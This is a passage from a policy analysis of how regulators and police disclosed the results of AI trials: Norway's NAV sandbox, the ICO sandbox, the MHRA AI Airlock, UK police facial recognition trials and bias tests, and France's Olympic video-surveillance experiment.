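NAV was in the sandbox from spring to autumn 2021. Its tool was almost ready when NAV joined, so the project was closer to a quality check than to joint development. Datatilsynet published the final report, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV*, in January 2022.

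The most important finding was about the data NAV used to build the model, including diagnoses, absence histories and free text from the sick notes of people previously on leave. EU data protection law, which Norway applies, lets a public authority use such data for its official tasks if national law provides a clear enough basis. NAV relied on provisions that let it collect information to decide whether a particular person needs a meeting. Datatilsynet doubted that these provisions also allowed NAV to use former claimants' health data to develop an AI tool.

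NAV had a better case for using the finished model to support an adviser's decision. Datatilsynet thought the existing provisions could allow this, but only if NAV also had a legal basis for developing the model. The report's summary omits this condition. It states that NAV has a legal basis for use and that the basis for development is uncertain, so someone who read only the summary might think NAV could go ahead.

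Datatilsynet proposed legislation as the remedy, arguing that a bill with a public consultation would give the development and use of AI in public administration a democratic foundation. Private advice could have warned NAV about the problem, but by publishing the report, Datatilsynet also told parliament and other agencies that Norwegian laws on personal data rarely allow for machine learning. The conclusion wasn't binding, and NAV remained responsible for deciding whether its work was lawful.

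Outsiders could examine the model before the report came out. *Prediksjoner av sykefraværslengde i NAV* (Høgåsen, 2021) is a case study of the model, based on a master's thesis that Høgåsen submitted in June 2021, while the sandbox project was still running.

### Fairness and explanation in the NAV report

NAV had developed ways to check whether the model's outcomes differed by sex, age and diagnosis. It treated an unnecessary meeting as a less serious mistake than a missed one, because the law makes the meeting the default. Datatilsynet invited the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud to discuss which groups needed protection. The report also describes cases where an accurate prediction could lead to a bad recommendation, such as a pregnant woman who may be off work for months but obviously doesn't need a meeting.

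Checking for discrimination can conflict with privacy, because NAV has to know who belongs to a group before it can compare outcomes. The check is easier to justify if the model already uses that information. Otherwise, NAV needs a new legal assessment before using the data, and those people may reasonably not expect NAV to use it.

Datatilsynet also pointed out that human advisers discriminate too, though nobody measures it. A model would make it possible to measure unfairness that is now hidden in thousands of daily decisions, and officials would then face the awkward question of how much to accept. But the report's chapter on fairness describes NAV's method without giving an error rate or any results by group. A patients' organisation could use the report to argue that NAV needed a new law, but not that the model was unfair.

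What NAV had to explain depended largely on whether a human really made the decision. NAV hoped to eventually automate the meeting invitations completely. Datatilsynet thought the general ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects might apply when NAV called somebody to a meeting, because a person who didn't attend could, in the worst case, lose their sickness benefit. An automated decision not to call a meeting might be allowed, as long as the person had a real chance to ask for one.

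Even when an adviser makes the decision, Datatilsynet saw good reasons to explain the model to people on sick leave, one being that NAV has much more power than they do. It didn't think NAV necessarily had to release the source code, and noted that a less exact explanation may be easier to understand. It also warned that a busy or newly hired adviser might accept every recommendation, which would make the decisions automatic in practice. It recommended training, as well as routines to detect when this happens.

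### The ICO's terms

The ICO's *Sandbox terms and conditions* require participants to let the ICO name them and publish a short description of their product. The ICO later writes an exit report on the outcomes and any difficulties, and shows the participant a draft. The entry letter offers participants a chance to comment but doesn't mention a veto.

Participants also need the ICO's written consent to tell anyone, including customers and the people whose data they use, that they are in the sandbox. This rule is probably meant to stop companies from advertising the ICO's approval, which is a reasonable concern. But a ban on misleading claims would achieve that without making test subjects depend on the ICO's permission to learn that a regulator is involved. The ICO decides case by case whether a participant must give test subjects information as a safeguard.

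The ICO's *During the Sandbox* tells participants to mark anything they consider confidential, and the sandbox team has a legal duty to protect confidential information about businesses. The ICO is also subject to freedom-of-information law. When somebody requests sandbox documents, the ICO considers the exemptions for information given in confidence, commercial interests and the conduct of public affairs.

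The ICO's sandbox began with ten participants in September 2019. Its first two reports covered Heathrow Airport's project to automate the passenger journey and the work of Jisc, a non-profit serving universities and colleges, according to Research Live's *ICO releases first two regulatory sandbox reports*. The ICO's *Sandbox beta review* records that nine of the ten participants had completed the process by March 2021.

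A 2021 report covers the Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Great Britain. *Regulatory Sandbox Phase 1 Outcome Report* (2022) describes how the ICO examined whether online gambling companies could lawfully share data about their customers' behaviour, including sensitive personal data. The Commission brought this legal question to the ICO when the data sharing was only a proposal, whereas NAV's tool was almost finished when it went to its regulator. A report at that stage can include little about error rates, but people can read it while it is still fairly easy to object to the idea. The ICO has also released a redacted copy of its letter setting out the Commission's terms of participation.

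ICO reports can help people make precise requests for what the reports leave out, because they mention documents that readers might not otherwise know to ask for. In November 2023, a reader of the report on Smart Data Foundry, which provides financial data for research, asked for four documents the report mentioned: a data protection impact assessment, two assessments of whether the organisation's interests justified using people's data, and a toolkit for judging anonymisation. The ICO (2023) confirmed that it held information covered by the request.

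### The AI Airlock

The AI Airlock publishes more about how well systems work. The MHRA set it up to find out where the rules for medical devices don't fit AI, and some of the companies taking part run experiments on their products. None of this affects patients' treatment, because even in the "real-world" tests the software runs alongside normal care or on past or synthetic data, and doctors don't use its output to make decisions.

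The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 application* listed the reports that would follow: a project report from each team, a report on the lessons for regulation and an evaluation of the programme. It also said that participants would sign confidentiality agreements. Joining was free, but they had to fund their own tests.

The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. About 40 developers applied and the MHRA chose five, one of which withdrew after becoming insolvent. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) came out that October, more than six months after the tests ended. The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026, and the MHRA chose seven systems from 51 applications. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) came out in June, and the companies' case studies followed in July.

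Both reports describe failures and give some error rates. In the table, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model generates, and sensitivity is the share of real cases that a system detects.

| System | What it does | Published result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline (pilot) | Answers medical questions using official guidelines | No hallucinations in 436 questions, against 23 for a model without access to the guidelines | Trainees were over-represented among the clinicians |
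| AutoImpression (pilot) | Summarises radiology reports | An AI "judge" scored poor human-written text inconsistently | Nobody assessed the clinical accuracy of the summaries |
| FAMOS (pilot) | Monitors other medical AI in use | Staff at one of two hospitals relied too heavily on the AI | The study may have been too small to detect small effects |
| TORTUS (phase 2) | Writes clinical notes from recorded consultations | Signs of content beyond its intended purpose in about 39% of real-world notes, or 20% with safeguards on | The company ran the tests and analysed the results |
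| Octopath (phase 2) | Looks for cancer in images of tissue | About 91% sensitivity, with notable changes from week to week | The system took part only in a workshop |

The pilot report also discloses problems with the test methods. In the AutoImpression experiment, Philips used a language model to write 4,000 artificial radiology reports and a language model to judge the quality of the summaries. The MHRA disclosed that the hospital records behind the test had also been used to train the language model, contrary to best practice. Two radiologists scored a sample of the artificial reports, and their scores showed no significant agreement on any question and significant disagreement on one. Other developers could learn a lot from these details, which Philips would be unlikely to include in its advertising.

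However, the MHRA didn't check most of the underlying evidence in the pilot, including the companies' technical files and test data. It considered this appropriate because it was studying the rules, not approving the products. That is reasonable, but readers may assume that a regulator has verified the figures it publishes. Some of the results are also weaker than they sound. One test found no hallucinations in 436 questions, but even if those questions were typical of real use, the true rate could be as high as about 0.7%. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) calls the tests and reports "only a snapshot" of the companies' wider validation work.

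### One product, two error rates

TORTUS matters most to the public because clinicians in Britain already use it. It is intended to document consultations. The company certified it as a device in the lowest risk class, so no outside body had to approve it. It could add unsupported or suggestive content that influences a diagnosis or treatment, although clinicians have to review each note before saving it.

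The company's case study makes the problem look much less alarming than the table does. In its summary in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), TORTUS states that a safeguard against hallucinations reduced this "scope drift" in real-world use from 2.9% of text chunks to 1.3%. The MHRA's programme report counts whole notes instead, and by that measure the rate fell from 39% to 20%.

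Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose a note has 17 chunks, each with the same independent chance of containing such content. If that chance is 2.9%, about 39% of notes will have at least one affected chunk. If it is 1.3%, about 20% will. A patient would probably care more about the rate per note, since a single wrong statement can cause harm. The MHRA deserves credit for publishing that rate, because readers with only the company's summary could easily underestimate the problem.

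The case study also reports on a safeguard that blocked attempts to trick the software into going beyond its purpose. It worked in the laboratory but made little difference in practice, because real users rarely made such attempts. This is useful to regulators because a company could pass a demanding artificial test without fixing the errors that happen in ordinary use.

Publication also opened up the question of what error rate is acceptable. Some of the MHRA's advisers wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, though clinicians admitted they couldn't guarantee that accuracy themselves. Patients may also have views on the acceptable rate and on which errors are serious enough to count.

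Only three of the seven second-phase systems went through tests of this kind. The other four, including Octopath, took part only in workshops. DeepX, for example, discussed how to monitor a skin cancer tool across different skin tones, but the Airlock didn't test whether the tool worked equally well on all of them.

The MHRA's recommendations after the second phase included more guidance on human oversight and on changes to a device's purpose. The agency also suggested considering whether to publish each device's intended purpose alongside its registration, which would let outsiders compare that purpose with what the device does. Participants had complained that British law had no formal provisions for approving planned updates to AI devices in advance. Draft regulations containing such provisions came out while the MHRA was writing its report, but the timing doesn't prove that the Airlock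 led to them.

### Did publication put companies off?

The rise from 40 to 51 applications is weak evidence that publication doesn't drive companies away. The second round closed in July 2025, three months before the pilot report came out, so applicants hadn't seen how candid the MHRA would be. They also had three weeks to apply instead of two, and applications per week fell from about 20 to 17. The figures do show that dozens of companies will apply when they know a project report is expected.

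Some participants see publicity as a benefit. The University of Nottingham's evaluation of the pilot included 29 interview sessions with 25 people. Participants said the Airlock had raised their public profile and made their organisations seem more legitimate. In slides explaining why it favoured Norway's sandbox, NAV mentioned sharing its own innovations as well as getting faster answers to legal questions. In WiredGov's *Combining privacy and innovation*, Jisc's Andrew Cormack called his discussions with the ICO more productive than he had hoped, but this was an ICO press release and so unlikely to include complaints.

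The research agency Woodnewton evaluated the Airlock's second phase and found strong satisfaction. Participants and other stakeholders wanted faster processes, less administration, clearer terms and better use of experts. Most consistently, they wanted the programme to produce clearer guidance and policy changes. Excessive publicity was not a main theme of their feedback.

These evaluations asked people who had joined or worked with the programme, so they would miss any company that stayed away for fear of publicity. Large companies may be the most likely to stay away for that reason, since they have a reputation to protect and need the attention less. Only two of the pilot's applicants were large companies, and about three quarters of applicants in each round were businesses with fewer than 50 employees. The MHRA instead attributes the low number of large companies to the short deadline,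 which gave large organisations too little time to approve an application internally.

The public also learns little from these schemes about more dangerous tests, which developers can keep out of them. NAV's model would help decide who attends a meeting, and Datatilsynet thought its effects might be too minor to count as discrimination even if it treated groups differently. In July 2026, the ICO said that existing sandboxes give limited support to tests on live data that push legal boundaries, according to MLex (2026). It thought a sandbox with temporary exemptions from data protection law was feasible, but only with new legislation and safeguards for people's rights.

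Even in a low-risk project, the worst findings may never reach the public. Participants comment on the ICO's drafts and write their own Airlock case studies, and readers can't tell what they persuaded a regulator to cut or left out themselves. Such reports do sometimes include unfavourable findings, as with NAV and TORTUS, but those examples don't show how often worse findings were omitted.

The Airlock's third phase should provide a better test of whether publication deters companies. MHRA's *AI Airlock* page gives 6 October 2026 as the phase's launch date, so companies can read what the MHRA published about earlier participants before applying. A sharp fall in applications from medical device companies would be the first real sign of a deterrent effect. The total number of applications could be misleading, because the MHRA is now also encouraging academics and other developers to apply.

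## Police facial recognition trials in London and South Wales

Police in London and South Wales tried live facial recognition on people walking through ordinary streets, and officers stopped and arrested some of them because the software flagged them. By contrast, companies choose to enter a sandbox, and the AI Airlock didn't change any patient's treatment. Still, both police forces were fairly open about their trials. They announced where the cameras would be, and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) let outside researchers watch from its control room. The Met paid for its own trials, while the Home Office paid for most of the South Wales ones.

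### From a face to an alert

The judges who later ruled on the South Wales trials explained the technology in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). It works roughly like this:

1. The police draw up a watchlist of people they are looking for, mostly using photographs taken in custody. The software turns each face into a set of numbers.
2. A camera films everyone who walks past. The software picks out the faces and turns them into numbers too.
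3. The software compares each passing face with the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. If a score reaches a set threshold, the software alerts an officer.
5. The officer compares the two pictures and decides whether colleagues nearby should stop the person.

The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but the police can change it. Lowering it produces more false alerts, while raising it misses more wanted people. Choosing the threshold is therefore partly a policy decision about how many innocent people the police may bother in order to find one more wanted person.

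### One trial, two error rates

In February 2020, the Met's cameras saw 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus in central London. According to Big Brother Watch, the software produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. There are two common ways to turn this into an error rate:

- Seven false alerts divided by 8,600 faces is 0.08%, or about one face in 1,200.
- Seven false alerts divided by eight alerts is 87.5%.

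The police tend to quote roughly a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, while campaigners tend to quote the share of alerts that are wrong, which officers can use to judge how far to trust an alert. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

The two error rates differ so much because very few people in a crowd are on the watchlist. A later trial by the British Transport Police at London railway stations is an extreme example. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the force scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false. The error rate was about 0.0003% as a share of faces scanned and 100% as a share of alerts.

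Neither figure includes the wanted people the software missed. To measure how many it missed, testers need to know who walked past, so the Met put police officers and technical staff on a separate watchlist during its trials.

### Ten deployments in London

The Met used facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019, including once to help another force at the docks in Hull. The dates and numbers come from *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, by University of Essex academics Fussey and Murray (2019).

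| Place and date | People on the watchlist | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2016 | 266 | 1 |
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2017 | 528 | 96 |
| Remembrance Sunday, Whitehall, November 2017 | 42 | 7 |
| Hull docks, June 2018 | 144 | 0 |
| Stratford, June 2018 | 489 | 5 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 306 | 1 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 |
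| Romford, January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 |

The Met's first five deployments took place before it had put any detailed information online. In July 2018, almost two years after the first deployment, it opened a website with its legal reasoning and its data protection assessment, which it had no legal duty to publish. From then on, it usually issued a press release several days before each deployment, although senior officers knew this would give opponents more time to organise protests. In a statement reprinted in Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019), the Met said that officers had also handed out leaflets, put up posters and explained the technology to passers-by.

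People could find out when and where the cameras were running, but it was harder to learn whom the police were looking for and why. The Metropolitan Police had not consulted the public before the trials began. Officers cited "Community Impact Assessments" as evidence that the cameras reassured residents, but the planners had compiled these assessments from police statistics and intelligence without asking any residents.

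People who read a sign usually still had time to avoid the cameras, though at one site this meant an 18-minute detour. But officers sometimes treated this as suspicious. This is a basic problem with combining research and policing, because people who avoid the cameras to withdraw from the experiment, as van de Poel's conditions would allow, may look guilty to the police.

The Met could have started with volunteers, as the authorities did in Berlin. The London Policing Ethics Panel pointed out in 2018 that a simulation could have measured the error rates without involving the public. The Met did run a volunteer trial in April 2019, after the ten deployments, and its evaluators thought it taught them little about real policing. That may be true of how officers respond to an alert, but it's a weak reason for not measuring basic accuracy on volunteers first.

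### The Essex researchers in the control room

Fussey and Murray observed the last six deployments. They sat with the officers who received the alerts, attended briefings and planning meetings, and read the Met's legal documents. The Met refused none of their interview requests. A public research council paid for the study.

The software produced 46 alerts in those six deployments, of which the researchers could analyse 42. Officers dismissed 16 as mistaken and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases, but lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the software had correctly identified eight as being on the watchlist and misidentified 14.

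Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81% inaccurate. That figure counts all 34 alerts that weren't verified as correct, but nobody had checked the identity of 20 of those people. The share of false alerts was therefore between 33%, if all 20 were correct matches, and 81%, if none were. Among the people officers stopped, it was 64%.

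The 64% figure reflects the officers' judgment as much as the software's accuracy, because an officer had judged each of those matches credible before anyone made a stop. Human checking was therefore a much weaker safeguard than it sounds. During the second Romford deployment, officers on the street had the alerts on handheld devices and frequently overruled colleagues in the control room who had decided not to stop someone. The researchers described a "presumption to intervene".

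Watchlists could also be out of date. The software flagged some people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for lesser offences, although the Met had justified the deployments by citing serious crime.

No statute explicitly allowed the police to use live facial recognition. The Met cited six sources of law, but the researchers thought only two could imply such a power: the common law and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which regulates surveillance cameras. They also found that the Met hadn't properly considered less intrusive alternatives or the effect on people who weren't on the watchlist. They concluded that a court might well find the trials unlawful.

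The Met saw a draft and declined to use its right of reply. Thompson reported that, after publication, the Met complained of a negative and unbalanced tone. The complaint is hard to sympathise with because the Met could have corrected the draft, but the Met deserves credit for giving the researchers such free access.

The Met's own evaluation focused on technical performance. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the force said the cameras identified 70% of suspects and wrongly flagged only one face in 1,000. After the ten trials, the force announced that the technology was going "operational".

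These figures are less at odds with the Essex results than they seem. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and five of them are on the watchlist. At the Met's rates, the software would flag three or four of those five and about ten other people by mistake, so roughly three quarters of its alerts would be false. If 50 of the 10,000 were on the watchlist, about 22% of alerts would be false. The Met's evaluation could therefore be accurate even if most of the system's alerts were wrong.

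### What South Wales Police had not checked

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. It advertised deployments on social media, put large notices on its vans and around the site, and handed out cards. The judges still thought that many people were unaware that it had scanned their faces.

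Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was twice near facial recognition cameras used by South Wales Police, in a shopping street before Christmas 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He sued the force with support from the campaign group Liberty and lost in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously ruled in his favour on three of five grounds.

On the first ground, the judges held that the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion for the interference with privacy to be "in accordance with the law". The policies allowed officers to put wanted or vulnerable people on a watchlist, but also people "where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone of interest to the police. The policies also set no real limits on where officers could use the cameras.

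The judges held that a police force's own policies can count as law for this purpose if the force publishes them. They didn't say that Parliament had to pass a statute. Some disclosure is therefore a condition of legality, and a force that kept its watchlist rules secret would be acting unlawfully even if the rules were excellent.

The second successful ground followed from the first. The force had assumed in its data protection assessment that it wasn't infringing anyone's right to privacy, so the assessment was inadequate.

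The third was about bias. British public authorities must by law consider whether their policies might disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race or sex. South Wales Police relied on an officer's analysis of 290 alerts, 208 of which were false. White people accounted for about 98% of both the correct and the false alerts, so the officer saw no sign of racial bias.

The judges rejected this because he didn't know the ethnic make-up of the crowd. If ethnic minorities were 1% of the people scanned but 1.5% of those wrongly flagged, the software would be wrongly flagging them at a higher rate, even though nearly all its mistakes involved white people. Nobody could supply the missing figure, because the software deleted the data of everyone it didn't match, much as the EU's AI Act requires after police tests without consent.

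The police could have tried to inspect the data that NEC, the Japanese company behind the software, had used to train it, but NEC refused to release the details because they were commercially sensitive. The judges thought the refusal might be understandable but didn't accept it as an excuse. The police still had to find out whether the software was fair, because they couldn't delegate that duty to the manufacturer. In the iBorderCtrl case, by contrast, commercial secrecy was largely enough to settle the dispute.

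The judges held that the duty was the same even though the police were only running a trial, and that it might be "all the more important" to gather such information before or during one. This seems right, since a police force that doesn't measure bias during a trial will have no basis for judging the risk when it decides what to do next.

Bridges lost his argument that the interference was out of proportion to the benefits. The judges considered the effect on him negligible, and held that it didn't become serious because the police had the same effect on many other people. They also had no clear evidence that the software was biased. The only remedy they granted was a declaration that the police had broken the law, which left the force free to resume using facial recognition once it had fixed the problems. According to the Court of Appeal's press summary, the force did not intend to appeal.

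### Testing for bias outside the street

The obvious way to check the software for bias is to test it on people whose age, sex and ethnicity are known. The Met received Home Office money for this in August 2021, a year after the judgment, according to the National Physical Laboratory's report (NPL, 2023). The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for three police uses, including live recognition. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) explains that both forces knew from American government tests that their algorithm performed well, but wanted to know how it performed in operational conditions.

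Such a test can also benefit other forces. In March 2026, the laboratory assessed live recognition software from another company, Corsight, using the images it had collected for the Met's 2022 study. According to NPL (2026), the purpose was to help the police choose settings that are both effective and fair. Because the laboratory reused the images, the software did not first have to be tested on members of the public without their knowledge.

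Figures from live deployments remain hard to interpret. The Met's 2025 report gave a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, or about ten false alerts. In the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force acknowledged that eight out of ten false alerts involved black people, but said the sample was very small and the imbalance wasn't statistically significant.

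Whether that is correct depends on the racial make-up of the people scanned. If half of them were black, eight or more out of ten would be black by chance about 5% of the time. If 40% were, this would happen only about 1% of the time. Readers therefore need to know the make-up of the crowd, as the judges did in the Bridges case.

### The bias that ministers knew about

The most serious findings concerned different software, used for retrospective facial recognition. Police forces across the UK use it after an event to compare a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database.

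On 4 December 2025, the Home Office published the laboratory's test of this software, which is made by Cognitec, and its own *Summary* (2025). It also published a test of the software intended to replace Cognitec's in a new national service. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the existing system's false positive rates as 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people.

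At those rates, if the police ran 10,000 searches for each group, all for people who weren't in the database, the software would wrongly suggest a match about four times for white people, 400 times for Asian people and 550 times for black people. Trained staff review the suggestions, but the Essex study is a reason not to rely too heavily on their review.

In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones (2026) said that the Home Office received initial findings showing potential bias in March 2024. If that date is right, the public had to wait 21 months to learn of them. Another minister, Lord Hanson (2025), said in *Biometrics* that the test contracts were signed that same month. The two answers are hard to reconcile, though the laboratory may have begun work before the contracts were signed.

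Some police forces also knew about the bias. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* cites documents showing that forces successfully argued for reversing a measure that had reduced the bias, because it gave them fewer potential suspects. They had a real reason to object, since fewer suggestions can mean more unsolved crimes. But reversing the measure to catch more suspects also meant wrongly suggesting more black and Asian people, and the police made that trade-off without the public knowing there was a decision to make.

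The data protection regulator, the ICO, might have objected on the public's behalf, but it did not know about the bias either. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police about their use of data.

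The police changed how they used the software in response to the early findings, then changed it back. The Home Office could say that the findings were drafts, but this usual objection to publishing early results carries little weight when the police had already acted on them. The findings were eventually published as links among the consultation documents for a new law, which explains the title of Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

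The Home Office seems to have commissioned the test partly because of the Bridges ruling. In an earlier answer, Jones (2025), in *Police*, said that it had done so to let forces check whether they were meeting their equality duty, which South Wales Police had breached. Bridges could bring his case because the deployments were public enough for him to know he had been near the cameras. Openness about the trials therefore contributed to the ruling, which probably contributed to better tests, but the government still did not publish the results promptly.

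### Arrests and expansion

Police argue mainly that live facial recognition finds wanted people whom officers would otherwise miss. Hackney Citizen's *‘Treating us all as suspects’* (2025) reported 580 arrests in 12 months. In October 2025 the Met began a pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras mounted on lamp posts and other street furniture instead of police vans. It led to more than 100 arrests in three months, according to the IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*.

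These numbers are substantial, but they don't show how many of the suspects the police would have caught anyway or how many were convicted. The Met also says that nobody has been arrested because of a false alert, so the usual harm from a mistake is an unwarranted stop. That is less serious than a wrongful arrest, but it would matter more to someone the police keep stopping.

The Metropolitan Police says in *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer* that 85% of Londoners support the technology and that it is helping to build trust, with 74% now trusting the Met. The second claim is doubtful because people may trust the Met for many other reasons, and a single survey figure can't show how much the technology contributed.

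Critics object that a series of trials became permanent policing without a vote. *MPS called up on false claim of LFR support* (Thompson, 2020) reports that Paul Wiles, then the Biometrics Commissioner, complained that the Met had wrongly claimed his support, and that he thought Parliament should decide whether the police could use the technology. In *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (London Assembly, 2026), Garbett, a Green member of the assembly, said that the Met was expanding its use of facial recognition without clear legal authority or transparency and that the technology disproportionately affected black and brown communities.

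The objection that Parliament never voted on the trials is persuasive, even though the Court of Appeal didn't require a statute. Publishing a policy doesn't give people's representatives a chance to reject it. Parliament could have legislated at any time, including before the trials began, as the French parliament did when it authorised an experiment with algorithmic video surveillance. In Britain, the Met moved from trials to regular use within months of an independent study that questioned the trials' legality.

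The police wanted the technology and would probably have adopted it at least as quickly after secret trials, so it would be unfair to blame disclosure for the expansion. But the trials helped them present it as tested. When the Met began using it operationally, its assistant commissioner called it "a tried-and-tested technology", DIGIT reported, although the trials had done little to establish how useful it was for policing.

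Parliament may now have a say in how police use facial recognition. The government consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office promises a statute with specific powers and obligations, and a single independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) names the Police Reform Bill as the planned legislation and reports that the current commissioner supports the proposal but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards.

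A stronger regulator would help only if the government had to tell it about bad results, which didn't happen with the police database. The law could require the Home Office to give the new body every test report on receipt, and to publish the findings within a fixed period.

The range of uses may also grow. The day after the government's response, IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the Home Office was considering live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events. During its last London trials, the Met said it was looking only for people wanted for violent offences.

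## The French experiment with algorithmic video surveillance

The French parliament voted on the camera experiment before it began, and critics of the London trials had wanted the same for those trials. The *Loi n° 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023), passed for the 2024 Paris Olympics, let the police and public transport operators run AI software on live camera images at large events until 31 March 2025. The software raised an alert when it detected an event such as a person on a railway track. The law banned facial recognition, which the police in London and South Wales had tried without a specific statute.

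Nice, Marseille and other cities had acquired similar software before the law, and campaigners challenged some of these projects in court. In 2022 the data protection authority, the CNIL, said that only a specific law, passed after a democratic debate, could allow police to use such software in the street. The CNIL later explained that, by the same reasoning, a town cannot use it even to spot fly-tipping unless a law allows it (CNIL, 2024).

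### The rules in Article 10

Article 10 of the law set the rules for the experiment, which the official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), describes in detail. The rules permitted the software only to help protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, including on the transport serving them. A government decree listed eight things the software was allowed to detect: abandoned objects, weapons, movement in the wrong direction, intrusion into a closed area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd surges, overcrowding and fire.

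Staff set the software up by drawing a zone on a camera's image and choosing a threshold, for example more than ten people standing at a density of over five per square metre. When the software detected a match, it showed the operator the camera, the time and the type of event. The screen did not show what had set off the alert, so the operator had to find it and then decide whether to send anyone.

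A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for up to a month. The operator also had to update its data protection assessment and send the CNIL a commitment to follow the rules. The constitutional court's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2023) upheld Article 10 on the condition that a prefect end an authorisation immediately if the reasons for it no longer applied.

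The government had to give parliament an evaluation three months before the experiment's end date. *Amendement n° CL201* (Belluco, Regol and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the evaluation also be published online by the same deadline, and the committee examining the bill agreed. The evaluation committee had 13 independent members, including four members of parliament, and ten members from the police, the transport operators and other bodies close to the experiment. One of those ten was the interior ministry official who chaired the experiment's steering committee, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent. However, the independent members alone wrote the chapter on how well operators had informed the public.

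### One main supplier

Much of the public information about the contracts comes from this evaluation. The interior ministry ran a single national tender in late 2023, and the national testing laboratory compared five products. The ministry wanted to try several of them, so it divided the contract by region and gave each region a different first-choice company. But apart from the city of Cannes, only organisations in the Paris region took part. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP all used software from Wintics. Cannes used a product from Videtics, and nobody tried the third supplier's product.

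By January 2025 the ministry had committed about €886,000 to the contract, and the SNCF, the RATP and Cannes were due to repay their shares. By the end of 2024, operators had used the software on about 800 cameras at 33 events.

### What the software detected

| Event | Published results | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics: 1,222 correct alerts, 324 false. SNCF, six events: 660 correct, 233 false | People on a platform can appear to be on the track |
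| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics: 21 detections, none false | Few cases |
| Overcrowding | RATP, Olympics: 305 correct, 41 false. Paris police, Paralympics: 401 detections, 42 false | Operators often set high thresholds to limit alerts |
| Crowd surges | Paris police, Paralympics: 2 detections, none false | Too few cases to judge |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics: 42 correct, 151 false. SNCF, Olympics: 102 correct, 168 false | Confusion with benches, bins and puddles |
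| Weapons | Cannes only, with no total | Confusion with gestures, bag straps and pushchairs |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics: 7 detections, 3 false | Confusion with car lights, signs and reflections |
| Falls | No figures; the Paris police dropped it after early tests | Confusion with objects of a similar size |

The committee considered the software satisfactory at detecting intrusion, movement in the wrong direction and overcrowding, uneven at detecting abandoned objects and weapons, and very unsatisfactory at detecting fires and falls. The software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects.

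An alert could be correct without being useful, such as when maintenance workers entered a closed area. The RATP received 2,085 alerts of the three types in the table during the Olympics. About three quarters were correct, but the RATP considered only 14 relevant to its operations, or about one in 150. Of the SNCF's 102 correct alerts about abandoned objects, 81 were for cleaning equipment.

Few alerts led anyone to act on the ground. The committee counted one intervention by the Paris police and seven by the SNCF. In Cannes, the software sent 37,194 alerts during the film festival, none of which required sending an officer. Officers did respond to a weapon alert at the Christmas market, where they found a blunt katana won at a funfair stall. The RATP claimed 62 "operational interventions", but according to the committee these were cases passed to the security control room, and only a few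 led to an intervention.

The small number isn't decisive, because police, soldiers and volunteers were everywhere during the Olympics, and the software is meant for places with too few staff. It was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it monitored a large area with no permanent patrols. It also helped the SNCF spot someone on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord, where preventing even one death would matter a great deal. The committee called the software's operational value limited but real, and found that the experiment hadn't infringed public freedoms.

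### What nobody measured

The operators supplied the figures, and each used its own definitions. Committee members checked what they could by visiting control rooms and interviewing staff. The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics because, they said, officers weren't yet using the software enough. They also failed to tell the committee in time about some of the Olympic sites, including the Palace of Versailles.

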